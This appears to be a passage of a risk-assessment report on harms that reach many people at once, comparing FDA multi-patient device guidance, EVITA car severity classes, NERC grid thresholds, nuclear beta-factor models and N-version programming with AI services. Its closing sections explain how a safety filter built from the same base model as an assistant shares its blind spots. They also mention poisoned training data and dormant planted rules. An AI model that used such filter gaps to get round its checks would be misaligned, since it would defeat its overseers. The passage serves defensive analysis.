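Suppose five companies screen the same million job applicants and each wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 500,000 wrongful rejections. If the companies' mistakes are independent, all five reject about 0.1⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10 applicants. If the companies use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, all five reject the same 100,000 people. The total and each company's error rate are the same in both cases, but with the shared model, 100,000 people are shut out of all five companies rather than about 10.

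Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example that is 0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenisation. Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people got wrong results from every system available. Improvements to one system rarely helped these people and mostly benefited those whom another system already served correctly.

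Both studies looked at ordinary errors. An attack could have the same pattern if several banks used one model to detect fraud and it missed scams written in a particular language. Customers who spoke that language would be exposed at all of those banks, and switching between them wouldn't help. No bank could see this pattern from its own records alone.

### Losses too small to report

In the attack that takes a dollar from each of a million people, suppose 1% of the victims notice and 1% of those complain. The provider gets 100 complaints, which could easily pass for billing errors. If 80% of the thousand people who each lost $1,000 notice and half of those complain, the provider gets 400 complaints, four times as many, even though that attack had a thousandth as many victims.

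Fraudsters have relied on this. In a case the US Federal Trade Commission brought in 2010, they had put small charges on more than a million payment cards, and the great majority of the charges went uncontested.

Complaints are a poor measure of how many people were affected when each person's loss is small. The provider can spot the problem more easily than any victim, because a million identical charges stand out in its records even if each one looks trivial. But someone has to search those records without waiting for a complaint.

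### From deaths to privacy, money and manipulation

HSE warns that its criterion for 50 deaths may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Such limits are less suitable still for AI services. For an event with a million victims, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 10⁻³ ÷ 10¹², or one in a quadrillion a year. No provider could show that an attack was that unlikely, and leaking a million email addresses is much less harmful than causing a million deaths.

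The method is more useful than the numbers, as long as each curve covers harms of similar severity. Deaths are easy to count, but for financial harm the analyst has to decide how large a loss makes someone a victim. The one-dollar attack has a million victims if any loss counts, but none if a victim must lose more than $100. Drawing one curve for any loss and another for losses above a week's income would show how many people the attack reached and how many it hurt badly.

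Privacy harm is harder to estimate because a provider may know exactly whose records a thief copied but not what the thief will do with them. The harm may come years later or never. An analyst can still plot a curve of the number of people exposed, but the misuse of their data needs a separate estimate.

The method works worst for manipulation. Suppose an attacker alters an assistant with a million users so that the share who buy a certain product rises from 10% to 10.5%. About 5,000 people bought it because of the attack, but nobody can tell which of the 105,000 buyers they are. The number of victims could reasonably be put at a million, 105,000 or 5,000. If the attacker had shifted votes instead, the harm would also fall on people who had never used the assistant, and a count of its users would miss them.

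## How do medical devices, cars and power grids handle attacks on many units?

An F–N curve needs a yearly frequency for events of each size, and nobody can supply reliable frequencies for deliberate attacks. Regulators and engineers who work on medical devices, cars and power grids have other ways to account for how many units one attacker could reach. Medical device makers describe how one attack could harm many patients. A European car project gave attacks on many vehicles a higher severity class. North American grid rules apply stricter controls to any system that can disrupt more than a set amount of power.

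### Medical devices: a description of multi-patient harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), published on 3 February, explains what security information manufacturers should submit. The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 a separate law has required security information for most new devices that can connect to the internet. The 2026 edition made only minor changes to the previous one, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

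The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe a device's security architecture in at least four "views", each with diagrams and explanatory text:

- The global system view covers the device and everything it connects to, including update servers and hospital networks.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the device and its surroundings would resist or respond to an attack that could harm several patients.
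- The updateability and patchability view follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device.
- Security use case views cover individual functions, such as delivering therapy or sounding an alarm, where a compromise could affect safety.

The multi-patient harm view exists because an attacker may be able to compromise many connected devices at the same time. The FDA's example is a hospital whose bedside monitors all restart at once. If one monitor restarts, a nurse can watch that patient until it comes back. But if a ward has 24 monitored patients and six nurses, each of whom can watch two patients closely, restarting every monitor together leaves 12 patients with nobody watching them. An engineer who tested one monitor at a time would find only a short interruption that harmed no one.

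Appendix 2 of the guidance lists what to include in each view. The manufacturer should identify every part of the system, including its own servers, and every direct or indirect route between two parts. For each route, it should state whether data, code or commands travel along it, who may use it, how the two ends confirm each other's identity, and what happens if the connection breaks partway through. It should also explain how the system creates, stores, transfers and checks each password or key, and where the checks happen. A reviewer should then be able to follow a command from the manufacturer's server to the patient's device.

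The details about keys may be the most useful for assessing an attack on many patients. Suppose a company has sold 20,000 infusion pumps. If every pump accepts commands signed with the same key, someone who steals that key may be able to control all of them. If each pump has its own key, stealing one gives access to only one pump, but a break-in at the server that stores all the keys would still expose every pump. The diagrams should show both possibilities.

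However, Appendix 2 doesn't include the number of patients an attack could reach, so a company could supply everything on the list without saying whether a stolen key controls 20 pumps or 20,000. The FDA expects more detail for more complex devices. A device with only a USB port will probably need one multi-patient harm view, while a device with wireless and cloud connections may need several because it may give an attacker several ways to harm many patients.

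The FDA also recommends this view for experimental devices in clinical trials, although it does not specifically recommend that manufacturers submit a full threat model at that stage. A trial may involve only a few dozen patients, so the FDA evidently doesn't recommend the view only for products with many users.

The FDA says these risks may need a different assessment "due to the different nature of the risk". It doesn't describe that assessment, so manufacturers might reasonably handle the same risk differently. In the monitor example, the manufacturer would have to rate a simultaneous restart separately from a single one, because the harm to each patient depends on how many other monitors have failed.

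Some components are also shared across companies, so no one company can see every product a flaw affects. The FDA mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two groups of flaws in widely used third-party software that raised safety concerns about many kinds of medical device. Each manufacturer can describe what such a flaw would do to its own products, but a hospital may have affected products from several companies. To help find them, the FDA asks for a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in a device. The law requires one for the internet-capable devices it covers.

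### Exploitability in place of probability

Medical device makers usually estimate the risk of an accident from its severity and probability. They can test a thousand batteries to see how often one fails, or count the faults in devices already in use. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so it recommends rating exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness.

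The FDA gives the example of a software fault that appears occasionally in normal use and does little harm. An attacker who finds out what causes it may be able to trigger it continuously. Suppose a hospital has 500 monitors, and each freezes for ten seconds once every 10,000 hours. One of the 500 would freeze about every 20 hours, and two would almost never freeze together. If an attacker could trigger the fault over the network, all 500 could freeze at the same moment and stay frozen. The rate of accidental freezes would not help the hospital estimate this risk.

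A manufacturer assessing a new device can assume that a weakness is as easy to exploit as possible, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. If a tester hired by the company exploits a weakness, the FDA expects attackers to be able to exploit it more easily over time. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker already controls the hospital's network, and remove any weakness on the US government's list of weaknesses attackers are known to use.

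The FDA's claim about probability is probably too broad. In the study of attack records discussed earlier, Allodi and colleagues predicted some of the habits of mass attackers, so past data can help predict common attacks on large numbers of computers. The claim is much stronger for a rare attack on one manufacturer's update server, for which there may be no past cases.

Exploitability also leaves out the attacker's motive. Two pump models with the same weakness could get the same rating even if one has ten users and the other has 100,000. The larger fleet may be a more attractive target, so a threat model that uses exploitability needs to record separately how many users one compromise could affect.

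### The 2018 draft

The FDA first tried to use harm to multiple patients to sort devices. Its October 2018 draft guidance put a device in the higher of two risk tiers if it could connect to another product or a network and a security incident could directly harm multiple patients (Mintz, 2018). The tier would determine both the design requirements and the documents a manufacturer should submit (Hogan Lovells, 2018).

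According to the National Law Review, the draft listed pacemakers and implantable defibrillators as examples of higher-tier devices. A pacemaker has only one patient, so it meets the test only if the analyst considers every copy of that model together. This was a change from asking what could go wrong with a single device.

An article on JD Supra warned that manufacturers might struggle to decide which tier applied to devices the draft did not name. Almost any connected device that sells more than one unit could harm multiple patients if an attacker found a serious enough flaw, so most manufacturers of connected devices would have had to say that theirs could. Under the 2026 guidance, which has no such tiers, manufacturers are asked to describe how an attack could harm multiple patients and what would stop it, which gives a reviewer much more to examine than a yes or no. A yes-or-no test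 would be just as uninformative for AI services, since nearly all of them have shared components.

### Cars: the 2015 recall and the rules that followed

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep Cherokee's engine and brakes over its mobile data connection while someone was driving it. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software. The company said it knew of no injuries from such an attack.

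Owners could install the update themselves or take the car to a dealer, but updating 1.4 million vehicles this way would take a while. Meanwhile, the company blocked the route through the mobile network. Because a remote attacker could reach many cars through that network, this one change protected them without any action by their owners.

In many countries, carmakers now have to consider attacks on many vehicles before they can sell a new model. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, explains that United Nations vehicle regulations and the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 both require a threat analysis and risk assessment. The relevant regulation, UN Regulation 155, makes cybersecurity part of a vehicle's official approval. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, sets out how to do the analysis.

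For a server that lets owners unlock their cars from a phone, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst identifies what needs protection, such as the integrity of the unlock command.
2. They describe what would happen without that protection. For instance, thieves could open cars without a key.
3. They rate the harm to road users in terms of safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy.
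4. They work out the routes an attacker could take, such as stealing an employee's password or breaking into the server, and rate how feasible each one is.
5. They combine harm and feasibility into a risk value, then decide whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it.

Regulation 155 covers the manufacturer's servers as well as the car. Its list of threats includes attackers using back-end servers to attack vehicles, disruption of a server that vehicles depend on, and loss or theft of the data it holds. An analyst who looked only at the car might treat the server as a trusted source of commands, much as the diagram of a single Copilot session treats the standing instructions.

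A server of this kind can reach every car connected to it, so the analyst has to decide how much worse that makes an attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the ISO/SAE standard as setting high-level principles and compares several more detailed methods that manufacturers can use to follow it. One of these, EVITA, has an explicit rule for attacks on more than one vehicle.

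### Cars: one class higher for multiple vehicles

EVITA was an EU-funded research project whose members included BMW, Bosch and Continental. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, adapted an existing scale for injuries in car accidents. They added privacy, financial and operational harm, and made room for attacks on several vehicles. Their scale runs from 0, for no harm, to 4. These are the classes for injuries and financial loss:

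| Class | Injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | About €10 |
| 2 | Severe, or light to moderate in multiple vehicles | About €100, or about €10 each for multiple vehicles |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal, or severe in multiple vehicles | About €1,000, or about €100 each for multiple vehicles |
| 4 | Life-threatening or fatal in multiple vehicles | About €1,000 each for multiple vehicles |

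The same harm moves up one class if it affects multiple vehicles. This rule is simple to apply and ensures that analysts consider other vehicles, but the increase is the same for two vehicles as for two million. An attack that took €10 from each of a million drivers would be in class 2, despite a total loss of €10 million, while an attack that cost a single driver €1,000 would be in class 3.

Ruddle and colleagues use the effort an attack takes to estimate how likely it is to succeed. They assume that someone will attempt any attack that offers a benefit, however small, which is close to the FDA's reasoning. The analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Easy attacks have low totals and get a probability score of 5, while the hardest attacks get a 1.

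For example, faking wireless messages to a car scores 8 points for effort, which gives it the highest probability score, 5. Exploiting a flaw in how the car's communications unit handles outside connections takes longer and needs more expertise, so it scores 23 points for effort and gets a probability score of 2.

The project combines severity and probability in a chart. For harms other than injuries, every entry in the chart fits a simple formula, with any negative result counted as zero:

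risk level = severity class + probability score − 3

Suppose an attacker could use the flaw in the communications unit to take €1,000 from every driver of a popular model. The risk level would be 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. If another attacker could use faked messages to take €100 from one driver, the risk level would be 2 + 5 − 3 = 4. The attack on one driver would rank higher, even if the other attack affected ten million people. Harm to many vehicles adds only one level, which a slight increase in the attack's difficulty can cancel out.

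This is a severe weakness for comparing attacks on fleets. The scale does better with injuries, though, for which the project also considers whether the driver could avoid an accident. If an attack that no driver could counteract caused life-threatening injuries in multiple vehicles, a probability score of 2 would give a risk level of 6, on a scale whose top levels are 7 and "7+". Ruddle and colleagues designed the method in 2009 to set priorities for the electronics inside a car, so they had less reason to distinguish between a hundred vehicles and a million.

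Ruddle and colleagues give an attack more points the more effort it takes, so their scoring reflects one benefit of attacking a shared component. An attack that requires access to more than 100 targets gets 10 points for access, while one that needs only brief access to a single server might get 1. The extra points could lower the first attack's probability score by up to two steps. However, the scoring combines the effort of finding a flaw with the effort of using it, even though Ruddle and colleagues note that later attacks are easier than the first. A criminal who has already broken into one car may therefore find the next thousand much easier than the score suggests.

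A severity class also has no effect unless somebody decides which protections it requires. Rosenstatter and Olovsson (2018), in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*, point out that EVITA doesn't link its security levels to a general set of requirements. Two carmakers could agree that an attack belongs in class 4 but choose very different protections against it.

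### Power grids: 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. *CIP-002-8*, the latest version of one of these standards, sorts computer systems into high, medium and low categories by the damage that losing or misusing them could do. High and medium systems have to meet stricter security requirements than low ones.

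For power plants, the standard's rule on shared control systems applies to groups of generating units at one location with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts (MW). A control system there is in the medium category if units share it and it could, within 15 minutes, disrupt any combination of them totalling 1,500 MW or more. NERC (2016) clarified that "shared" refers to a discrete system that serves more than one generating unit.

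If a plant has four 500 MW units, each with its own control computer, an attacker who compromises one computer can disrupt only 500 MW, so none of the computers meets the 1,500 MW threshold. But if all four units depend on one fuel control system, and its failure could stop three of them within 15 minutes, that system is in the medium category because 3 × 500 = 1,500 MW. Under the standard, the category depends on how much generation the system could disrupt, regardless of the system's size or price.

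This gives the plant's owner a reason to divide the system. If one fuel control system served two units and a separate one served the other two, each could disrupt at most 1,000 MW, and neither would meet the threshold. This would limit the damage from an attacker who could get into only one of them. However, if both systems had the same software and password, an attacker who broke into one could probably break into the other and stop all 2,000 MW. The test measures each system's reach separately, so it would not count this shared weakness.

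The 15-minute limit comes from NERC's definition of the equipment these standards cover, quoted in FERC (2013). The limit focuses the rules on systems that could disrupt the grid before operators have much time to react. It also excludes slower attacks, such as altering maintenance records so that a turbine fails several months later.

According to guidance accompanying an earlier version of the standard, NERC derived the 1,500 MW threshold from the reserves that grid operators keep for a sudden loss of generation. The threshold is therefore related to some extent to how much loss the grid can absorb. EVITA's one-class increase for multiple vehicles has no comparable basis.

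### Many small devices under common control

A solar farm may produce only 50 MW, and the panels on one house perhaps 5 kilowatts (kW). No single device at either site comes near the threshold, but someone who controlled enough of them could disrupt the grid.

The standard deals with part of this problem by adding up the power controlled from one place. If a company runs 30 solar farms of 50 MW each from one control centre, and all the farms are on the same interconnected grid, the total of 1,500 MW puts the control centre's systems in at least the medium category, even though no single farm would qualify. The standard treats some automatic systems for cutting off customers' power in the same way, with a lower threshold of 300 MW under a common control system.

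Someone may be able to control these devices from somewhere other than an operator's control centre. Solar panels need inverters to convert their output into the kind of current the grid uses, and manufacturers can often update inverters over the internet. At 5 kW each, 300,000 home inverters would total 1,500 MW, and one manufacturer's update server might reach that many. CIP-002 applies to companies that own or operate parts of the high-voltage system and doesn't list equipment manufacturers among them, so such a server could affect as much power as a large control centre without being subject to the same rule.

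Attackers could also target several systems at once that have nothing in common. Three plants that produce 600 MW each are all below the threshold, but together they produce 1,800 MW. NERC warned in 2019 that a coordinated attack on several low-category sites with remote access could affect an entire interconnected grid, according to Utility Dive. At the time of a later decision, FERC's acting chairman said that the vast majority of the grid's assets were in the low category.

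According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), NERC considered changing its criteria to deal with coordinated attacks. It then revised a different standard, CIP-003, to raise the minimum protection for low-category systems. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the changes in March 2026. Companies will have to confirm the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from sites with outside connections.

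Two members of the public said this was not enough. Tammer Haddad argued that requiring companies to detect intruders, but not to respond, would let intruders stay in a network and move further into it. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding, and wanted networks to be divided or given equivalent protection. FERC declined to add these requirements. It noted that companies with low-category systems must already have plans for responding to security incidents, and encouraged NERC to work on better ones.

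Haddad also proposed regional centres where utilities could defend themselves together. These could help utilities recognise a coordinated attack, which better detection at each site can't do alone. If 30 small sites each notice a minor intrusion on the same night, each may reasonably treat it as a local problem unless someone compares their reports.

On the same day, FERC approved CIP-002-8 with a new definition of a control centre. CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before the previous version does, under the implementation plan described in FERC (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date when the group of standards that includes the previous version is due to start. The 1,500 MW test for shared plant systems is older and already applies.

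### What the three methods would ask of an AI provider

An AI provider following the FDA's method would have to describe every route by which a compromise could reach many users. For the system prompt, that would include who can edit it, how the publishing system checks their identity, which servers deliver it, and how the provider would restore the previous text. The description could also cover effects that appear only at scale, such as a support team receiving 100,000 requests in a day. To fill the gap in Appendix 2, the provider should also state how many users each route reaches.

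EVITA's method would require less work. The provider would rate the harm to one user, then raise the rating by one class if the attack could harm others too. But nearly every attack on a shared component would get the same increase, whether it affected 200 people or 200 million. A useful version for AI would need to raise the rating in several steps, perhaps one for every hundredfold increase in the number of users affected.

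The grid's method would need a threshold, such as stricter controls for any system through which one change could affect a million users within 15 minutes. For the earlier example of an assistant with 700 million weekly users, the number who would receive a changed system prompt in 15 minutes is:

700,000,000 × 15 ÷ 10,080 minutes in a week ≈ 1.04 million

The system for publishing prompts would just meet the threshold. If it could release a change to only 1% of users in the first 15 minutes, and an attacker could not get around that limit, the number of users reached in that time would fall to about 10,400. A provider would then have the same reason to limit the reach of its publishing system as a plant owner has to divide a control system. Microsoft's Agent Framework, at about 287 downloads an hour, would reach only about 72 computers in 15 minutes. It would fall below a threshold based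 on users, even if one of those computers held the keys to a large company's servers.

A 15-minute limit would also miss poisoned training data, which may take months to reach users, and a hidden rule that stays inactive until every agent has installed it. And harms from AI are harder to add up than megawatts. A million users who see a misspelt word would count the same as a million whose agents delete their files, unless the provider had separate thresholds for different kinds of harm.

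| Method | What the provider must produce | How an outsider could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required description | Diagrams of the routes from shared components to users | Expert review of whether any routes are missing | It may leave out the number of users |
| Severity class | A harm rating, raised if many users are affected | Comparison with the published scale | It treats two users and two million alike |
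| Numerical threshold | An estimate of users affected within a set time | Recalculation from access rights and usage records | It can miss slow attacks and combinations of smaller ones |

These methods can work together. A provider might use a threshold to decide which systems need a full description, then use the description to look for combinations the threshold would miss. It would still have to examine some systems below the threshold to find those combinations.

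### Is there evidence that they work?

The evidence is mostly about whether the methods are practical. The FDA writes that its principles are "expected to have a positive impact" on safety and effectiveness. That is reasonable, but comparing devices reviewed with and without a multi-patient harm view would provide much stronger support. The FDA recommends that manufacturers track how long they take to fix a weakness and how long the fix then takes to reach devices in use. Those figures could eventually show whether fleets are becoming safer more quickly, but they could not separate the effect of the multi-patient harm view from that of everything else manufacturers do.

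EVITA's effort scores are expert estimates that Ruddle and colleagues made for cars without the security measures they were planning. They used the estimates to choose protections, and testing the estimates would require comparing them with later attacks. The Jeep demonstration confirmed that a remote attack on a car was possible, but it did not test whether one extra severity class leads carmakers to make better decisions.

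An advantage of the grid rules is that auditors can enforce them. A company violates CIP-002 if it puts too many of its systems in a lower category than it should, and the standard defines four levels of violation based on how many systems the company misclassified. This is evidence that a threshold can produce consistent classifications. It is much harder to establish whether those classifications prevent blackouts, because large attacks are rare.

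There is better evidence of where the methods fail. NERC's categories did not deal adequately with coordinated attacks, so it had to add protection for low-category systems. The FDA's two tiers do not appear in its current guidance.

Researchers could test the required description on AI systems without waiting for a disaster. They could give two groups of analysts the same fictional assistant, with weaknesses planted in its shared components, and ask only one group to describe how an attack could harm many users. If that group found more weaknesses in the same time, AI providers would have a good reason to adopt the practice, though the experiment would not measure how many attacks it would prevent.

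## How do nuclear and aviation engineers handle failures with one cause?

Nuclear and aviation engineers rely on redundancy, meaning two or more units that can each do the same job. Redundancy only works if whatever stops one unit leaves another running. For example, a power plant with two separate fuel control systems gains little from the second if one password opens both. Engineers in both fields have worked on problems like this for decades, though mostly with accidents in mind.

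Suppose a reactor has two safety channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if both contain a relay from the same faulty batch, the second is likely to fail when the first does, and multiplying the two probabilities gives too low a figure.

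### The beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US report of 1975. The simplest of the models engineers now use is the beta-factor model. It divides a unit's failures into a share β whose cause also disables its twin, and a remainder that affects only that unit. (This β has nothing to do with the branching ratio of a spreading compromise, which has the same symbol.) If each unit fails with probability q, then:

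chance that both fail = β × q + [(1 − β) × q]²

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If 10% of the failures are shared, the two safety channels give:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times worse than one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. The table shows that even a little sharing makes the result much worse, and that a third channel then helps very little.

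| Share of failures with a shared cause | Both of two channels fail | All three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column is pessimistic because, in the model, a shared cause always disables every unit. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover more elaborate models, such as the multiple beta-factor model, in which a shared cause can disable only some of the units.

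β alone doesn't show how safe a system is. Suppose better maintenance halves the failures that affect only one channel. Each channel now fails 0.00055 of the time instead of 0.001, but β rises from 10% to about 18% because the shared failures remain. The chance of losing both channels has hardly changed. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the plant had become nearly twice as safe by looking only at the individual channels, or that it had become more dangerous by looking only at β.

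### Where do the values of β come from?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, keeps a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the plants' failure reports for equipment failures that contributed to these events, classify them, and use them to estimate parameters for risk models.

Shared-cause failures are rare, so estimates of β are rough. Suppose the records contain 40 failures of one type of valve, and four of them had a cause that also disabled the valve's twin. The best estimate of β is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both could then be anywhere from about one in 30,000 to one in 4,000. This range also assumes that analysts classified all 40 failures correctly. If two valves stick a week apart because of the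 same bad grease, the analyst has to decide whether to count one shared failure or two separate ones.

Analysts also have to decide which components to group together, usually those with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Leaving a valve out of the group is equivalent to setting its β to zero. NRC staff and the laboratory have discussed revising their guidance on these groups, and on failures that cross from one reactor unit to another, because uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failures. Still, according to another NRC report, the increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a lapse that inspectors find at a plant.

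When there are too few failure records to estimate β, engineers can score the design against a checklist, as the international safety standard IEC 61508 proposes. The checklist gives credit for features such as physical separation, so β depends partly on a judgement about the design.

### Zones, outside events and shared faults

Aviation's guidance puts more weight on finding shared causes than on estimating how often they occur. Manufacturers can use SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) when they have to show that a design meets certification requirements. Its common-cause analysis has three parts, which Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* summarises. For an aircraft with two flight control computers, they would work roughly like this:

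- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft one compartment at a time. If both computers sit in the same bay, a technician replacing one might damage the other's cables.
- Particular risk analysis considers outside events such as fire, lightning or a burst engine rotor. Moving the computers to separate bays doesn't help if one piece of the rotor can cut the wiring to both.
- Common mode analysis looks for faults that the units share through their design, manufacture, maintenance or software. Two computers at opposite ends of the aircraft will still fail together if they run the same program and it cannot handle a particular input.

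R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008) adds cascades, in which one failure causes the next. A compromise that agents pass to one another resembles a cascade, whereas a bad update that every agent installs is like a single cause behind many failures.

The safety assessment usually includes a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Where two failures must both happen, the tree joins them with an "AND", and the engineer multiplies their probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent. AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* warns that they may not be, so engineers need specific studies to establish independence or to justify accepting its absence.

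For the two computers, the argument might go as follows:

1. The engineer states the claim, for example that no single event can disable both computers.
2. They list everything both computers depend on, including power, cooling, sensors, wiring routes, software, the written specification and the maintenance crew.
3. For each item, they either change the design to remove the dependence or give evidence that its failure is rare enough to accept.
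4. They turn each design feature they relied on into a requirement and test it. Otherwise someone who later moves a cable to save weight could undo the argument without knowing it.

Showing that the computers come from different suppliers would not be enough to pass the third step, because the suppliers may buy the same chip or work from specifications with the same mistake.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

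Hardware often fails because it wears out, and two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. A software fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right input arrives, so, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, the success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software. Engineers nevertheless hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes, which would let N-version programming provide a similar benefit. In this method, each team writes its own version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority's answer.

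Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

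Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

In one pair of programs, the Virginia version failed 2,297 times and the Irvine version 936 times. Their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country and had probably never met. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, which is about a third of the Irvine version's failures.

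Some of the shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students attacked the study. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and considered the programs too small to leave much room for diversity. They argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and said that a UCLA study with six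 versions had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study counted identical faults, but different faults can also make several versions fail on the same input, which causes a voting system to fail. They found no sign that the study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the versions could differ. Most importantly, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 versions produced by a method much like UCLA's and also found that they did not fail independently.

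The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor stand-in for an aircraft manufacturer, and Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But the critics had no controlled experiment showing that a stricter process would make failures independent. The NASA result is the strongest evidence in the dispute, partly because the critics could not easily claim that the NASA team misunderstood the technique.

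Extra versions can still improve reliability. In the Knight and Leveson data, a single version failed on average about once in 1,400 cases, and a group of three failed about once in 25,000, an 18-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once in 900,000 cases.

Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new attempts to use N-version programming. The early results look similar to the older ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five different AI models by majority vote and got less than half of the improvement they would have got if the programs had failed independently.

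#### How much can testing establish?

If two safety channels went through about three million test demands without failing together, an engineer could be 95% confident that their joint failure rate was below one in a million demands. Critical aircraft systems are much harder to test because regulators in practice expect no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level. They don't think informal arguments are strong enough to justify it either.

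### Layered safeguards in an AI service

AI developers also use redundancy. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their usual strategy as defence-in-depth, in which several layers of safeguards can prevent harm even if one fails. A provider might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, then use a second model, the filter, to check each answer before the user sees it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why layering techniques is attractive. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in 10 billion times, far better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. But under the beta-factor model, if one failure in ten has a cause common to all the techniques, the chance that they all fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, the same as for the single technique.

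Providers have good reasons to build the filter from the assistant's base model, since they already have it and know how to run it. But the filter may then fail on the same inputs as the assistant. Suppose an assistant gets a million risky requests a day and gives harmful answers to 1% of them, or 10,000. In the provider's tests, the filter misses 1% of harmful answers, so the provider expects 100 to get through. But suppose a fifth of the assistant's mistakes involve slang that neither model handles correctly. The filter misses all 2,000 of those and 1% of the other 8,000, which makes 2,080, about 21 times as many as the provider expected.

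The provider could discover this by testing the filter on the assistant's actual mistakes, where it would miss about 21%, instead of a standard set of harmful answers, where it would miss about 1%. An AI provider has an advantage over a nuclear operator because a popular service produces enough ordinary failures in a week to measure how many are shared. But it can find the shared failures only if people, or a system with different blind spots, check a sample of the answers the filter passed.

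More filters from the same base model would not help with the slang. *SAGE* (2026) gives the general result that no number of layers can bring the risk below the share that comes from common causes. Without measurements of how different the layers are, it may be safest to assume that the layers together are only as good as the best one. For this assistant, that would mean planning for as many as 10,000 harmful answers a day.

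The aviation studies suggest where else to look:

| Aviation study | What the model and filter might share | A question for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Servers, a configuration system, an administrator's account | Can one login change both? |
| Outside events | A cloud host, exposure to sudden surges in traffic | If the filter times out, does the answer go out unchecked? |
| Shared faults | A base model, training data, the same people labelling what is harmful | Which mistakes would both have learned? |

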